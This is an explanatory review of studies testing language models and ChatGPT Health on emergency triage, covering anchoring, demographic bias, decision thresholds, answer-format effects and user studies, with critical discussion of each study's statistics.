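The researchers had language models write 425 conversations between a nurse and a patient, based on real US emergency records. Two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. Six models assigned an ESI level at five checkpoints. The first came after four turns, which cover the patient's main complaint. The others came after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the remaining turns. For comparison, the models also received the full hospital records behind the generated conversations. The table gives the weighted kappa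 between each model's levels and the true levels for the 425 generated conversations.

| Model | Full record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

None of the models clearly improved when given the rest of the conversation, and the two Qwen models got significantly worse. The models scored higher on the conversations written by clinicians, with final scores from 0.48 to 0.63, but again showed no clear gain after the first four turns. With only 50 of these conversations, a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. Scores still leveled off when the models' reasoning modes were turned on. A majority vote of the six models did not help either,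 because they agreed with each other more than with the true triage level.

Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, which means relying too heavily on an early piece of information. In an invented example, a 61-year-old woman tells the nurse that she has had indigestion since supper. Level 4 might be reasonable for that complaint alone. A few questions later, she says the discomfort has spread to her jaw and she has been sweating, and the nurse measures a pulse of 112. The nurse now suspects a heart attack and moves her to level 2, but a model that has anchored on "indigestion" leaves her at level 4.

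Tests on completed records can miss this failure. The nurse may have written "chest discomfort spreading to jaw, sweating, pulse 112", with no mention of indigestion, so the model only has to recognise a familiar description.

### How clinicians compared, and how strong the evidence for anchoring is

Srirag and colleagues let the models decide at each checkpoint in a sample of 50 generated conversations whether to choose a triage level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models chose after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Three clinicians with emergency experience did the same task and usually waited longer. The clinicians' weighted kappas were 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943, although the abstract gives the range as 0.887 to 0.929. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.295.

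The clinicians' scores are surprisingly high, given that the trained raters in Düsseldorf reached only 0.82 with each other and the senior nurses in Hong Kong 0.89. The systems that generated the conversations started from records with a known ESI level, so they may have included hints that an experienced reader would notice. The three clinicians also co-wrote the paper. Still, the models read the same conversations and did far worse, so the clinicians did outperform them on this material. The gap between clinicians and models could be considerably smaller with real patients, who ramble and contradict themselves.

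The researchers then altered the conversations to find out which parts the models used. Deleting the first four turns lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, while deleting later turns made almost no difference. When they moved the opening turns to the end, the final scores returned to roughly their usual level. "Anchoring" may therefore not be the right word, because moving the complaint to the end should have changed the outcome if the models gave too much weight to whatever came first. They seem to depend on the complaint's content, wherever it appears, and to make poor use of everything else.

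Another measurement covered the four models whose weights are public. The researchers calculated how surprised each model was by the correct level, a quantity that grows as the probability p the model gives to that level shrinks:

surprisal = −ln(p)

Average surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 from the first checkpoint to the last. The probability the models gave to the correct level therefore typically fell to between about a half (e^(−0.74) ≈ 0.48) and a sixth (e^(−1.82) ≈ 0.16) of its starting value. More evidence made the models less likely to be right, or at least more confident when they were wrong.

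When the researchers asked Claude and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the later turns, both listed more for level 1 patients than for level 5 patients, so the models had not simply overlooked the later facts. However, the researchers measured surprisal in different models, so no single model has been through both tests. The most worrying finding for a hospital is that every model under-triaged level 1 patients at every checkpoint, usually by placing them at level 2 or 3.

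### Changing only the patient's race or sex

A model may also give weight to details that should not affect triage. To test this, researchers can copy a case, change only the patient's race or sex, and see whether the answer changes. Lee, Shang and colleagues made 12 versions of each patient's record in a small public set of US emergency records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial categories. They then compared the average triage level that each of seven models assigned to each group.

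GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average triage level of 2.38 and white men with identical symptoms 3.05. Asking it to reason step by step narrowed the gap from two-thirds of a level to about a quarter. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet also treated men and women differently, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's o3-mini showed no significant differences.

The paper describes white men as the lowest priority for all the models, but its table does not support this. GPT-4o gave the lowest priority to American Indian patients, and Gemini to Black men, though Gemini's differences could be due to chance. The table does show that the differences vary from model to model, so a hospital cannot assume that a bias found in one will appear in another. The 2026 journal version has a more severe title, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*.

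Omar, Soffer and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, which *Nature Medicine* published in April 2025. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with different social and demographic labels, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for others. They were also more likely to recommend advanced scans for patients labelled as high-income. All nine models showed these patterns, and neither the clinical details nor medical guidelines justified them.

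In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency vignettes. GPT-5's decisions varied with the patient's label at least as much as GPT-4o's had, and it seemed worse on several measures.

Models in both experiments often treated disadvantaged groups as more urgent, whereas the Californian nurses under-triaged Black patients more often than white ones. The two biases don't cancel out. Rushing people into an invasive procedure or a psychiatric assessment because of a label harms them, and it doesn't help a patient whose heart attack a nurse has missed.

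A single accuracy figure can hide such differences completely. Suppose a model assigns the right level to 70% of patients in each of two groups. In the first group, it over-triages 25% and under-triages 5%, and in the second, those figures are reversed. Overall accuracy is 70%, but patients in the second group are five times as likely to wait too long. Differences are even easier to miss in small groups. If a group makes up 2% of patients and the model's accuracy for them drops from 70% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points.

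In the children's test, GPT-5-mini identified the more urgent patient in a pair 73% of the time overall, but it strongly favored younger patients. When the pair was an infant and a teenager, it was right 89% of the time if the infant was more urgent and 52% of the time, close to chance, if the teenager was. Clinicians also tend to over-triage younger children, so the recorded triage levels probably lean the same way and understate the model's bias.

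Bias by age or sex is harder to test for than bias by race, because age and sex can legitimately affect how urgent a case is. Abdominal pain in a young woman may be an ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb and can cause fatal bleeding, so a model may be right to give her a more urgent level than a man with the same symptoms. Researchers therefore need clinicians to decide in advance which cases should get the same level regardless of age or sex.

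### Trading missed emergencies against false alarms

Accuracy also doesn't show the balance between a model's under-triage and over-triage errors. Lee, Jung and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a second prompt with three worked examples and an instruction to avoid under-triage when in doubt. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| | Basic prompt | Cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
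| Urgent patients missed, of 761 | 244 | 82 |
| False alarms, of 296 non-urgent patients | 33 | 198 |
| Total errors | 277 | 280 |
| Accuracy | 73.8% | 73.5% |

The second prompt reduced the number of urgent patients given a low priority by 162 but added 165 false alarms, so accuracy barely changed. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss an urgent patient than to raise a false alarm. The weighted error total falls from 1,253 to 608 if a miss counts five times as much as a false alarm, but rises from 409 to 1,072 if a false alarm counts five times as much as a miss.

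Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, use decision theory to make this choice explicit. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care. Sending the patient to hospital risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm. Not sending the patient risks a missed emergency, with an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Sending the patient is the cheaper choice whenever:

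p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%, so a 10% chance of an emergency justifies the trip. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Two doctors who agree that a patient has a 20% chance of a heart attack can therefore give opposite advice if they weigh misses and false alarms differently.

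Yamin and colleagues asked six models, each at three reasoning settings, for the probability of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another. The cases were vignettes from a test of ChatGPT Health at Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers then worked out what relative weight on missed emergencies and false alarms best explained each model's recommendations. Without instructions on what to prioritise, all the models treated a miss as worse than a false alarm, but how much worse varied widely between models and even between settings of the same model. A hospital that installs one of these models without further instructions therefore accepts a weighting that its staff did not choose.

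When told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral, most of the models sent more patients to hospital. GPT-5.4 followed the requested ratios closely. Anthropic's Claude models adjusted in the right direction but by less than the ratios required, and GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly adjusted when their reasoning was off.

The researchers conclude that the models they tested are good at ranking patients by risk, and that poor advice often reflects the wrong threshold. In their main analysis, the models gave an emergency a higher probability than a non-emergency between 95% and 99% of the time. But that analysis had only 64 emergencies, and each vignette came in 16 versions, so the emergencies probably represent just four different cases. Vignettes also state the important facts plainly. In the unfolding conversations, the models ranked patients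 poorly, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

The probabilities were often wrong, even when the ranking was right. A model may output 30% where a well-calibrated one would output 10%, so a hospital cannot take its threshold directly from the formula. Yamin and colleagues suggest that clinicians first decide how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. They could then run the model on a sample of their own reviewed cases and choose the threshold that gives the fewest total errors, counting each miss as that many false alarms. The hospital would need to repeat this whenever the company changed the model.

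## The 2026 stress test of ChatGPT Health and its replication

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026, first to a small group of early users. It is a separate space inside ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps and ask questions about them. In its launch announcement, OpenAI described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". The company also said that more than 260 physicians had helped shape how the model responds, including how urgently it encourages people to see a clinician, which is effectively triage.

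Two days after ChatGPT Health launched, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it would send emergencies to hospital. *Nature Medicine* published their results on 23 February. The press mostly reported that the chatbot had failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought needed it (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Within three weeks, a group in Australia posted a reply, blaming the format of the test. It has since run a larger experiment and withdrawn part of its argument.

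### Sixty cases under sixteen conditions

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 medical scenarios and wrote each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs or blood results. Three physicians used published guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels:

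- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The physicians agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.90. Half the vignettes had a single correct level, and for the other half the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels, such as C or D for a suspected blood clot in the leg.

The researchers then varied four details that should not change the answer: whether the patient was Black or of unstated race, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as having no insurance. They ran each of the 60 vignettes under all 16 combinations of these details, opening a new conversation each time, and collected the 960 answers between 9 and 11 January.

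Every prompt told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, explain itself in at most 150 words, choose one letter and state its confidence as a percentage. If it would normally ask a question, it had to choose a letter anyway. These are the results for the vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Under-triaged | Over-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
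| B: weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

In the non-urgent cases, ChatGPT Health over-triaged 61 of 64 answers when it had only symptoms and history, but 22 of 64 when it also had test results. Some of these errors are debatable. In one non-urgent scenario, a young adult has bright red rectal bleeding, and 31 of the 32 answers counted as over-triage. Any advice to see a doctor, even in a few weeks, would have counted as over-triage, but many doctors would want to examine that patient.

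When two levels were acceptable, 96% of the answers fell within the range and only 3 of 480 fell below it.

### The relative who plays down the symptoms

In the borderline vignettes, a friend or relative who made light of the symptoms changed the triage level more often. The level differed from the baseline answer in 32 of 240 answers with such a remark and in 8 of 240 without one. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. The raw counts give a smaller ratio:

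(32 ÷ 208) ÷ (8 ÷ 232) = 4.5

The published figure is larger because the statistical model compares answers to the same case, and for most cases the answer hardly ever changed. The remark raised the probability of a change fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%, so 11.7 does not mean that a change became nearly twelve times as likely.

The remark also did not reliably make the advice less urgent. According to the published peer review file, 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, about half, as chance would give. In the vignettes with one correct triage level, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark than without it (13.4% against 17.9%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

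Race, sex and obstacles to care had no statistically significant effect. Among the more serious clear cases, ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 17.0% of answers and the others in 14.3%, and the figures for women and men happened to be the same. The odds ratio for race was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the reviewers that this result does not rule out clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients.

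### Suicide-crisis messages

ChatGPT Health can follow an answer with a banner that links to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, the US helpline. In the main test, the banner appeared in all 16 answers about a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, but in none of the 16 answers when the vignette also included normal laboratory results. One reviewer called this potentially the study's most important failure and asked for more cases. The researchers added five scenarios on 27 January, bringing the total to seven scenarios, 14 vignettes and 224 answers. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers and never appeared for ten of the 14 vignettes.

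In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts are better evidence of inconsistency than of inversion. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers about patients with active suicidal thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 about patients with active thoughts and no method, and 2 of 32 about patients with only passive thoughts, who are usually at lower risk. All 16 banners in the first group came from one scenario, and all 23 in the second came from another. With so few scenarios, nobody can tell what triggers the banner, which is itself a problem for a safety feature. The written advice could still be sound when the banner was missing. In the psychiatric cases with one correct triage level, only 1 of 64 answers was under-triage.

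### Where the 52% comes from

Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as their sole correct answer. They describe two patients, each with and without measurements.

| Vignette | Under-triaged answers |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 |
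| **Total** | **33 of 64 (51.6%)** |

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen is slightly low, the fastest outward breath is about 60% of the patient's usual best, and carbon dioxide in the blood is slightly high. The carbon dioxide result is ominous because fast breathing normally lowers the level, so a high one suggests that the lungs are failing to keep up. ChatGPT Health noted that the attack was persisting but treated the patient's ability to "still speak in full sentences" as reassuring, and it chose C.

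The other patient is 23 and has type 1 diabetes. Diabetic ketoacidosis develops when the body has too little insulin and burns fat instead of sugar, which makes the blood acidic. It can kill within days or hours. In the answers that the researchers quote, ChatGPT Health correctly identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, partly because the patient was alert and able to sip water.

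All 33 under-triaged answers chose C, so ChatGPT Health never told these patients to stay at home. Of the 33 answers, 28 were about asthma. At the reviewers' request, the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding those to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%, but the researchers tested them more than two weeks later, and the model may have changed by then. Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product misses emergencies among its users, because the researchers chose the mix of conditions.

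The 64 answers also provide far less evidence than 64 independent answers would. If they were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 39% to 64%. But the answers to one vignette were mostly alike, and a third asthma-like case could have moved the total a long way in either direction. The test did establish a narrower but still serious problem. In January 2026, ChatGPT Health repeatedly gave the wrong level for a worsening asthma attack, including when the prompt contained the warning signs.

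### The reviewers' worries and OpenAI's reply

One of the three anonymous reviewers had raised most of these problems before publication. The reviewer did not think that real patients would write such prompts, and suggested letting the model answer freely and then matching its advice to the four levels, or at least listing the forced answers as a limitation. The reviewer also asked for the work to be presented as a stress test, and later observed that changing a patient's race or sex 16 ways does not amount to testing a model 960 times if the changes barely affect its output.

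Ramaswamy and colleagues adopted the stress-test description and added the limitation, but they did not run the free-text test. They replied that fixed options make the results reproducible and leave less room for interpretation afterwards. They had tried only one prompt template, in two versions. They also argued that the error rate was unlikely to be lower with real users, because tidy, complete vignettes are the easiest input a chatbot will receive. That is plausible for users who leave out symptoms, a problem researchers have since examined in tests with members of the public, but it does not follow for users who can answer a chatbot's questions.

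This is also the basis of OpenAI's objection that it designed the product for follow-up questions. A spokesperson quoted by Medical Economics said that only a limited number of people could use ChatGPT Health while the company worked on safety. Pulse, a British magazine for family doctors, reported that the company also said it continuously updates the model. Limited access doesn't affect whether the advice was right, and frequent updates soon make any single evaluation, favourable or not, out of date.

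Only an experiment could determine whether a different format changes the answer. For the asthma patient with measurements, it is hard to see what ChatGPT Health still needed to ask.

### An asthma case that free text rescued

In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney posted a paper whose title began *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*. The latest version, by Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), is titled *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, which is a much weaker claim. The March version contained one study, and the latest adds a second whose main result points the other way.

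For the March study, the researchers had language models write 17 scenarios under a physician's direction. They gave these to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, both with the Mount Sinai answer rules and as ordinary patient messages with no rules. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the rules and 70.1% without them. The two conditions differed in more than the answer format, because only the prompts with rules came with a background instruction to the model.

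A cleaner experiment used a single asthma case and changed only the required answer format. Each model answered 25 times in each format, and the table shows how many answers recommended emergency care.

| Model | Forced letter | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
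| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three models therefore recommended hospital in their free-text answers but mostly chose a less urgent option when answering by letter. The differences are far too large to be due to chance, but they come from a single case, which was one of the model-written scenarios rather than a Mount Sinai vignette.

The pattern did not hold for the Mount Sinai asthma vignette without measurements. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 chose emergency care under all 16 conditions. When the researchers removed the answer rules and asked twice more, both free-text answers were one level lower. In the same set of checks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes without measurements. It recommended emergency care in 13 of 16 answers when nobody played down the symptoms and in 3 of 16 when somebody did. Such remarks had only a weak effect on ChatGPT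 Health in clear emergencies, but that may not be true of other models.

### The replication on the original vignettes

The second study uses the 60 Mount Sinai vignettes themselves, in the version where all the patients are men and there is no stated race, no reassuring relative and no obstacle to care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a language model rewrite each one as a message from a patient, without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency.

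Six models then answered the cases in four formats, one for each combination of the two wordings and the two kinds of answer. They answered each case twice in every format except the original wording with free text, where they answered once. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as judges and assigned each free-text answer, including their own, to a level. Where the judges' totals differ, the table gives both.

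| | Original wording, letter | Original wording, free text | Patient's wording, letter | Patient's wording, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 80.6% | 84.4% | 78.7% |
| Asthma with measurements, rated D | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only, rated D | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis with measurements, rated D | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
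| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only, rated D | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 |
| Emergency under-triage | 16.7% | 35.4% | 20.8% | 50.0% |

The March version's results had favoured free text in a patient's words, but this format now did worst. The drop in accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7% is small, about two vignettes in 60. It is statistically significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.020), but the test treats six models' answers to the same vignette as unrelated, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers now state that their earlier claim, that natural interaction rescues triage, does not hold in general.

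Emergency under-triage changed much more. The same six models under-triaged a sixth of the emergencies in one format and half in another, and the 50% nearly matches the figure reported in the news. This result again comes from only four vignettes. The symptom-only asthma case, which most models under-triaged in every format, accounts for much of the under-triage.

When the models had to answer with a letter, they did slightly better on vignettes rewritten in a patient's words than on the originals. This counts against Ramaswamy and colleagues' argument that tidy vignettes are the easiest test. However, the rewrites kept every fact, including laboratory values that few patients could recite.

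### "Be seen today" on a four-level scale

When the judges rated a free-text answer to an emergency below D, they always rated it C. The answers for the ketoacidosis patient without measurements show why. The models typically wrote that this looked like ketoacidosis, that he should check his glucose and ketones now and be seen today, and that he should go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he could not check them.

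A patient who follows this advice goes to the emergency department if his meter shows a high reading or if he has no meter or test strips. He sees a doctor later that day only if he can check and the readings are reassuring. The judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. Their scale had no level for "today", between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". They often chose C, the 24-to-48-hour level, so an answer that would send many such patients straight to hospital counted as a missed emergency.

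For asthma without measurements, the models usually advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. This advice also became C, though a patient who followed it would arrive at least a day sooner than one who took C literally.

Same-day advice is not always enough. A person who feels sick and confused may misread a meter, or wait for the pharmacy to open to buy test strips. Advice to go now leaves less room for such mistakes. But a scale that gives the same score to "today, and sooner if your ketones are high" and "some time in the next two days" does not separate a cautious answer from a dangerous one.

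The score also depended on the judge. For the same 24 answers to the original wording with free text, one judge's ratings give an emergency under-triage rate of 46% and the other's give 25%. Most of that gap comes from the ketoacidosis case just described. A physician then labelled a sample of answers without seeing the judges' ratings. In a follow-up on 15 disputed answers, the physician always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but thought the official correct level was appropriate in only six. The physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe. Because the team deliberately picked difficult answers and used only one physician, who is also an author of the paper, these figures are better evidence about the scoring than about the models' safety.

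By a keyword count, 60% of the 720 free-text answers to prompts in a patient's wording made going to hospital depend on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that both formats cut this exchange short. Requiring the model to answer with a letter leaves no room for a question, and a single free-text answer is scored before the patient can reply.

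The researchers tried adding a long set of triage instructions to the patient messages. The program they used to read the answers at first misread those with bold type or similar formatting and reported over-triage that had not happened. After they fixed the program, GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 66.7%. Each model had only one run, but instructions that help one model may well harm another.

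### How much the format explains

The problem of scoring free text cannot explain Mount Sinai's 33 missed emergencies, because no judge interpreted those answers. ChatGPT Health itself chose option C, "See a doctor within 24-48 hours", and a user would have read those words. The format could still have contributed, because a model that would otherwise have answered "today" had to choose between two options that did not fit, and some models tend to choose the milder one.

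The asthma vignette with measurements provides the best evidence on this question. Given the original prompt, which also forced a single-letter answer, the six models in the replication chose D in all 12 answers. ChatGPT Health chose C for the identical prompt and for 12 of its 15 variants. Since the format was the same, something about the product must have differed. According to the Mount Sinai team's log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5-mini, a small model. The replication used newer and mostly larger models, several of them set to reason at length. A weaker model is the simplest explanation, though OpenAI's instructions to the model inside ChatGPT Health could also have contributed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not check because the product was not available in Australia.

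They prefer to compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's rate on the four emergency prompts they reused, where it under-triaged one, or 25%. This comparison correctly matches the prompts, but it rests on one answer to each, and one of those answers was unrepresentative. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the symptom-only asthma case in 15 of 16 conditions, and the replication used the only condition it got right. The overall rate of 52% describes the product's behaviour on these two patients better than the 25%.

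The paper's discussion sometimes claims more than the study design supports. It describes the free-text advice as "identical" to the advice behind the forced letters. But the models wrote a new answer in each format, so nobody can tell whether a model's choice of D reflected the same advice as its free-text answer "be seen today". Elsewhere the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the recommendation from a change in how it is scored.

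The physicians also disagree about the asthma patient. Ramaswamy and colleagues based the D on asthma guidelines and signs of approaching respiratory failure, but the Australian physician did not think D was the only defensible level. The objection is stronger for the symptom-only version, which keeps the D but leaves out the oxygen and carbon dioxide readings that most strongly justify it. The version with measurements accounts for 13 of the 33 missed emergencies.

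### Where the format effect arises inside a model

Researchers can inspect the inner workings of models whose weights are public, which they cannot do with ChatGPT. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) used three small public-weight models: Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 8 billion. They gave each model the 60 vignettes as patient messages, with and without a multiple-choice instruction at the end.

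The effect of the format depended on the model. When free text replaced multiple choice, the smaller Gemma's accuracy rose from 55.0% to 71.7%, while the larger Gemma's fell from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen also did somewhat worse with free text, but the difference could be due to chance.

In 14 cases, the smaller Gemma model chose B in the multiple-choice format when the correct answer was C, although its free-text answers were right. The researchers then tested every possible order of the advice options, and average multiple-choice accuracy rose to 69.8%, almost the same as with free text. The model did not keep picking B after the options were reordered, so a simple bias toward that letter does not explain the errors. They seem to have come from the original order of the options combined with the model's tendency to choose certain advice.

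To test whether the models had detected the emergencies, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity as it processed the case. The classifier separated cases in which emergency care was an acceptable answer from the rest with a c-statistic between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats, so the internal activity contained information about urgency. At the last point before the answer, the c-statistic fell to about 0.87 in the smaller Gemma model and 0.8 in the larger one, and to chance in Qwen.

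Another tool breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of components, some of which respond to recognisable subjects. The medical components the researchers had identified were active while the models read the case but inactive when the models chose an answer letter. In both Gemma models, components that responded most to the multiple-choice instruction accounted for more than 91% of the measured direct influence on that choice.

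Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues conclude that the format probably has its effect when the model turns its reading of the case into an answer. The evidence is suggestive but has large gaps. These models process text from left to right, so an instruction at the end cannot affect how they read the case before it, which guaranteed some of the similarity between formats. Information about urgency also faded by a similar amount before free-text answers, so fading alone cannot explain the formats' different results. When the researchers directly altered components linked to the format in the smaller Gemma, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. They have found activity that accompanies the effect but have not shown that it causes the effect, and ChatGPT Health may work differently from models this small.

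### Later tests with other emergencies

Forced choice does not always produce many missed emergencies. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) also required the chatbots to choose one of four triage levels, and scored only a single reply, which in effect ruled out follow-up questions. The chatbots under-triaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 answers (5.5%, 95% interval 1.8% to 15.9%). All 23 answers recommended assessment within 24 to 48 hours, the level just below emergency.

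The reasoning in those 23 answers resembles ChatGPT Health's reasoning about asthma. The chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly but recommended less urgent care because a classic danger sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. The results were otherwise quite different. ChatGPT Health did best in the middle of the scale, which Ramaswamy and colleagues attributed to models' general tendency to avoid extremes, while the psychiatric chatbots did worst there, with 19.6% accuracy for patients who needed an assessment within a week. Over-triage accounted for 97% of all the psychiatric chatbots' errors. The messages had a median length of 564 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, so this test also did not measure how well the chatbots could get information from a patient.

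Breathing problems, ChatGPT Health's weak point in January, remained difficult for some newer models. In the respiratory test by Xiao and colleagues, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 high-risk answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. That suggests progress at OpenAI, but the test used different questions and ordinary ChatGPT, so its 8% cannot be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 52% to measure improvement.

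### The product after the test

OpenAI has replaced the model that the Mount Sinai team tested. In June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for missing context. In the company's own evaluation, physicians rated the model's answers higher than those other physicians had written without AI, and found that it missed fewer warning signs or referrals. The announcement also reports a 71% fall over two months in health answers flagged for possible factual errors, but a factually correct answer can still recommend the wrong level of urgency.

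On 23 July, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT Health to users across the United States. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports that subscribers got GPT-5.6 Sol and free users got GPT-5.5 Instant. People with the same symptoms could receive advice from different models, depending on whether they paid. Mount Sinai had announced plans to test updated versions and to extend the work to children, medication safety and languages other than English.

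Neither study tested ChatGPT Health as people ordinarily use it. Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai used the real product but told it to ignore everything outside the message, which ruled out the connected medical records that distinguish it from ordinary ChatGPT. The Australian group, Fraile Navarro and colleagues, let models answer freely but tested different ones and stopped after one reply. Neither study included people who were ill or had to decide whether to follow the advice.

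Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would settle part of the dispute. Researchers would write the patient's answers in advance, let the chatbot ask questions, and score only its final recommendation. If the asthma patient's script included the measurements from the original vignette, the test would show whether the chatbot asks for them and whether it then sends the patient to hospital. Fixed answers would also avoid the need for a second language model, with its own tendencies, to play the patient. Researchers could rerun the same script each time OpenAI changes the model.

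## Members of the public deciding with a chatbot whether to seek care

In a 2026 KFF poll cited by *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbot triage, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The user has to describe the problem, read the reply, believe it and act on it, and a failure at any step can keep a correct answer from helping.

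### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford tested 1,298 members of the British public in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), first posted in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. The study used ten medical scenarios, and participants had to name the condition and choose a level of care, up to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three language models or to a control group that used its usual sources.

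Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) summarise the main result in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. The models named the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios on their own, but people using the same models named it in fewer than 34.5%.

Modest losses at several steps can produce a drop of this size. Suppose that users give the model enough facts in 70% of conversations, that the model then names the right condition in 95% of those, and that users accept the suggestion in 52% of the remaining cases. These numbers are invented, but their product is close to the observed result:

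0.70 × 0.95 × 0.52 = 0.35

A perfect model would raise the total only to 0.70 × 1 × 0.52 = 0.36. If the losses are mostly on the user's side of the conversation, improving the model's medical knowledge will barely help.

In the Oxford transcripts, users left out important facts and did not always use the models' suggestions, and small differences in wording changed the advice. However, the participants were not ill, and the models dated from 2024. A patient can check whether the pain gets worse on breathing in, while a healthy volunteer can report only what the scenario contains. But a patient may also be too frightened or too sick to type much.

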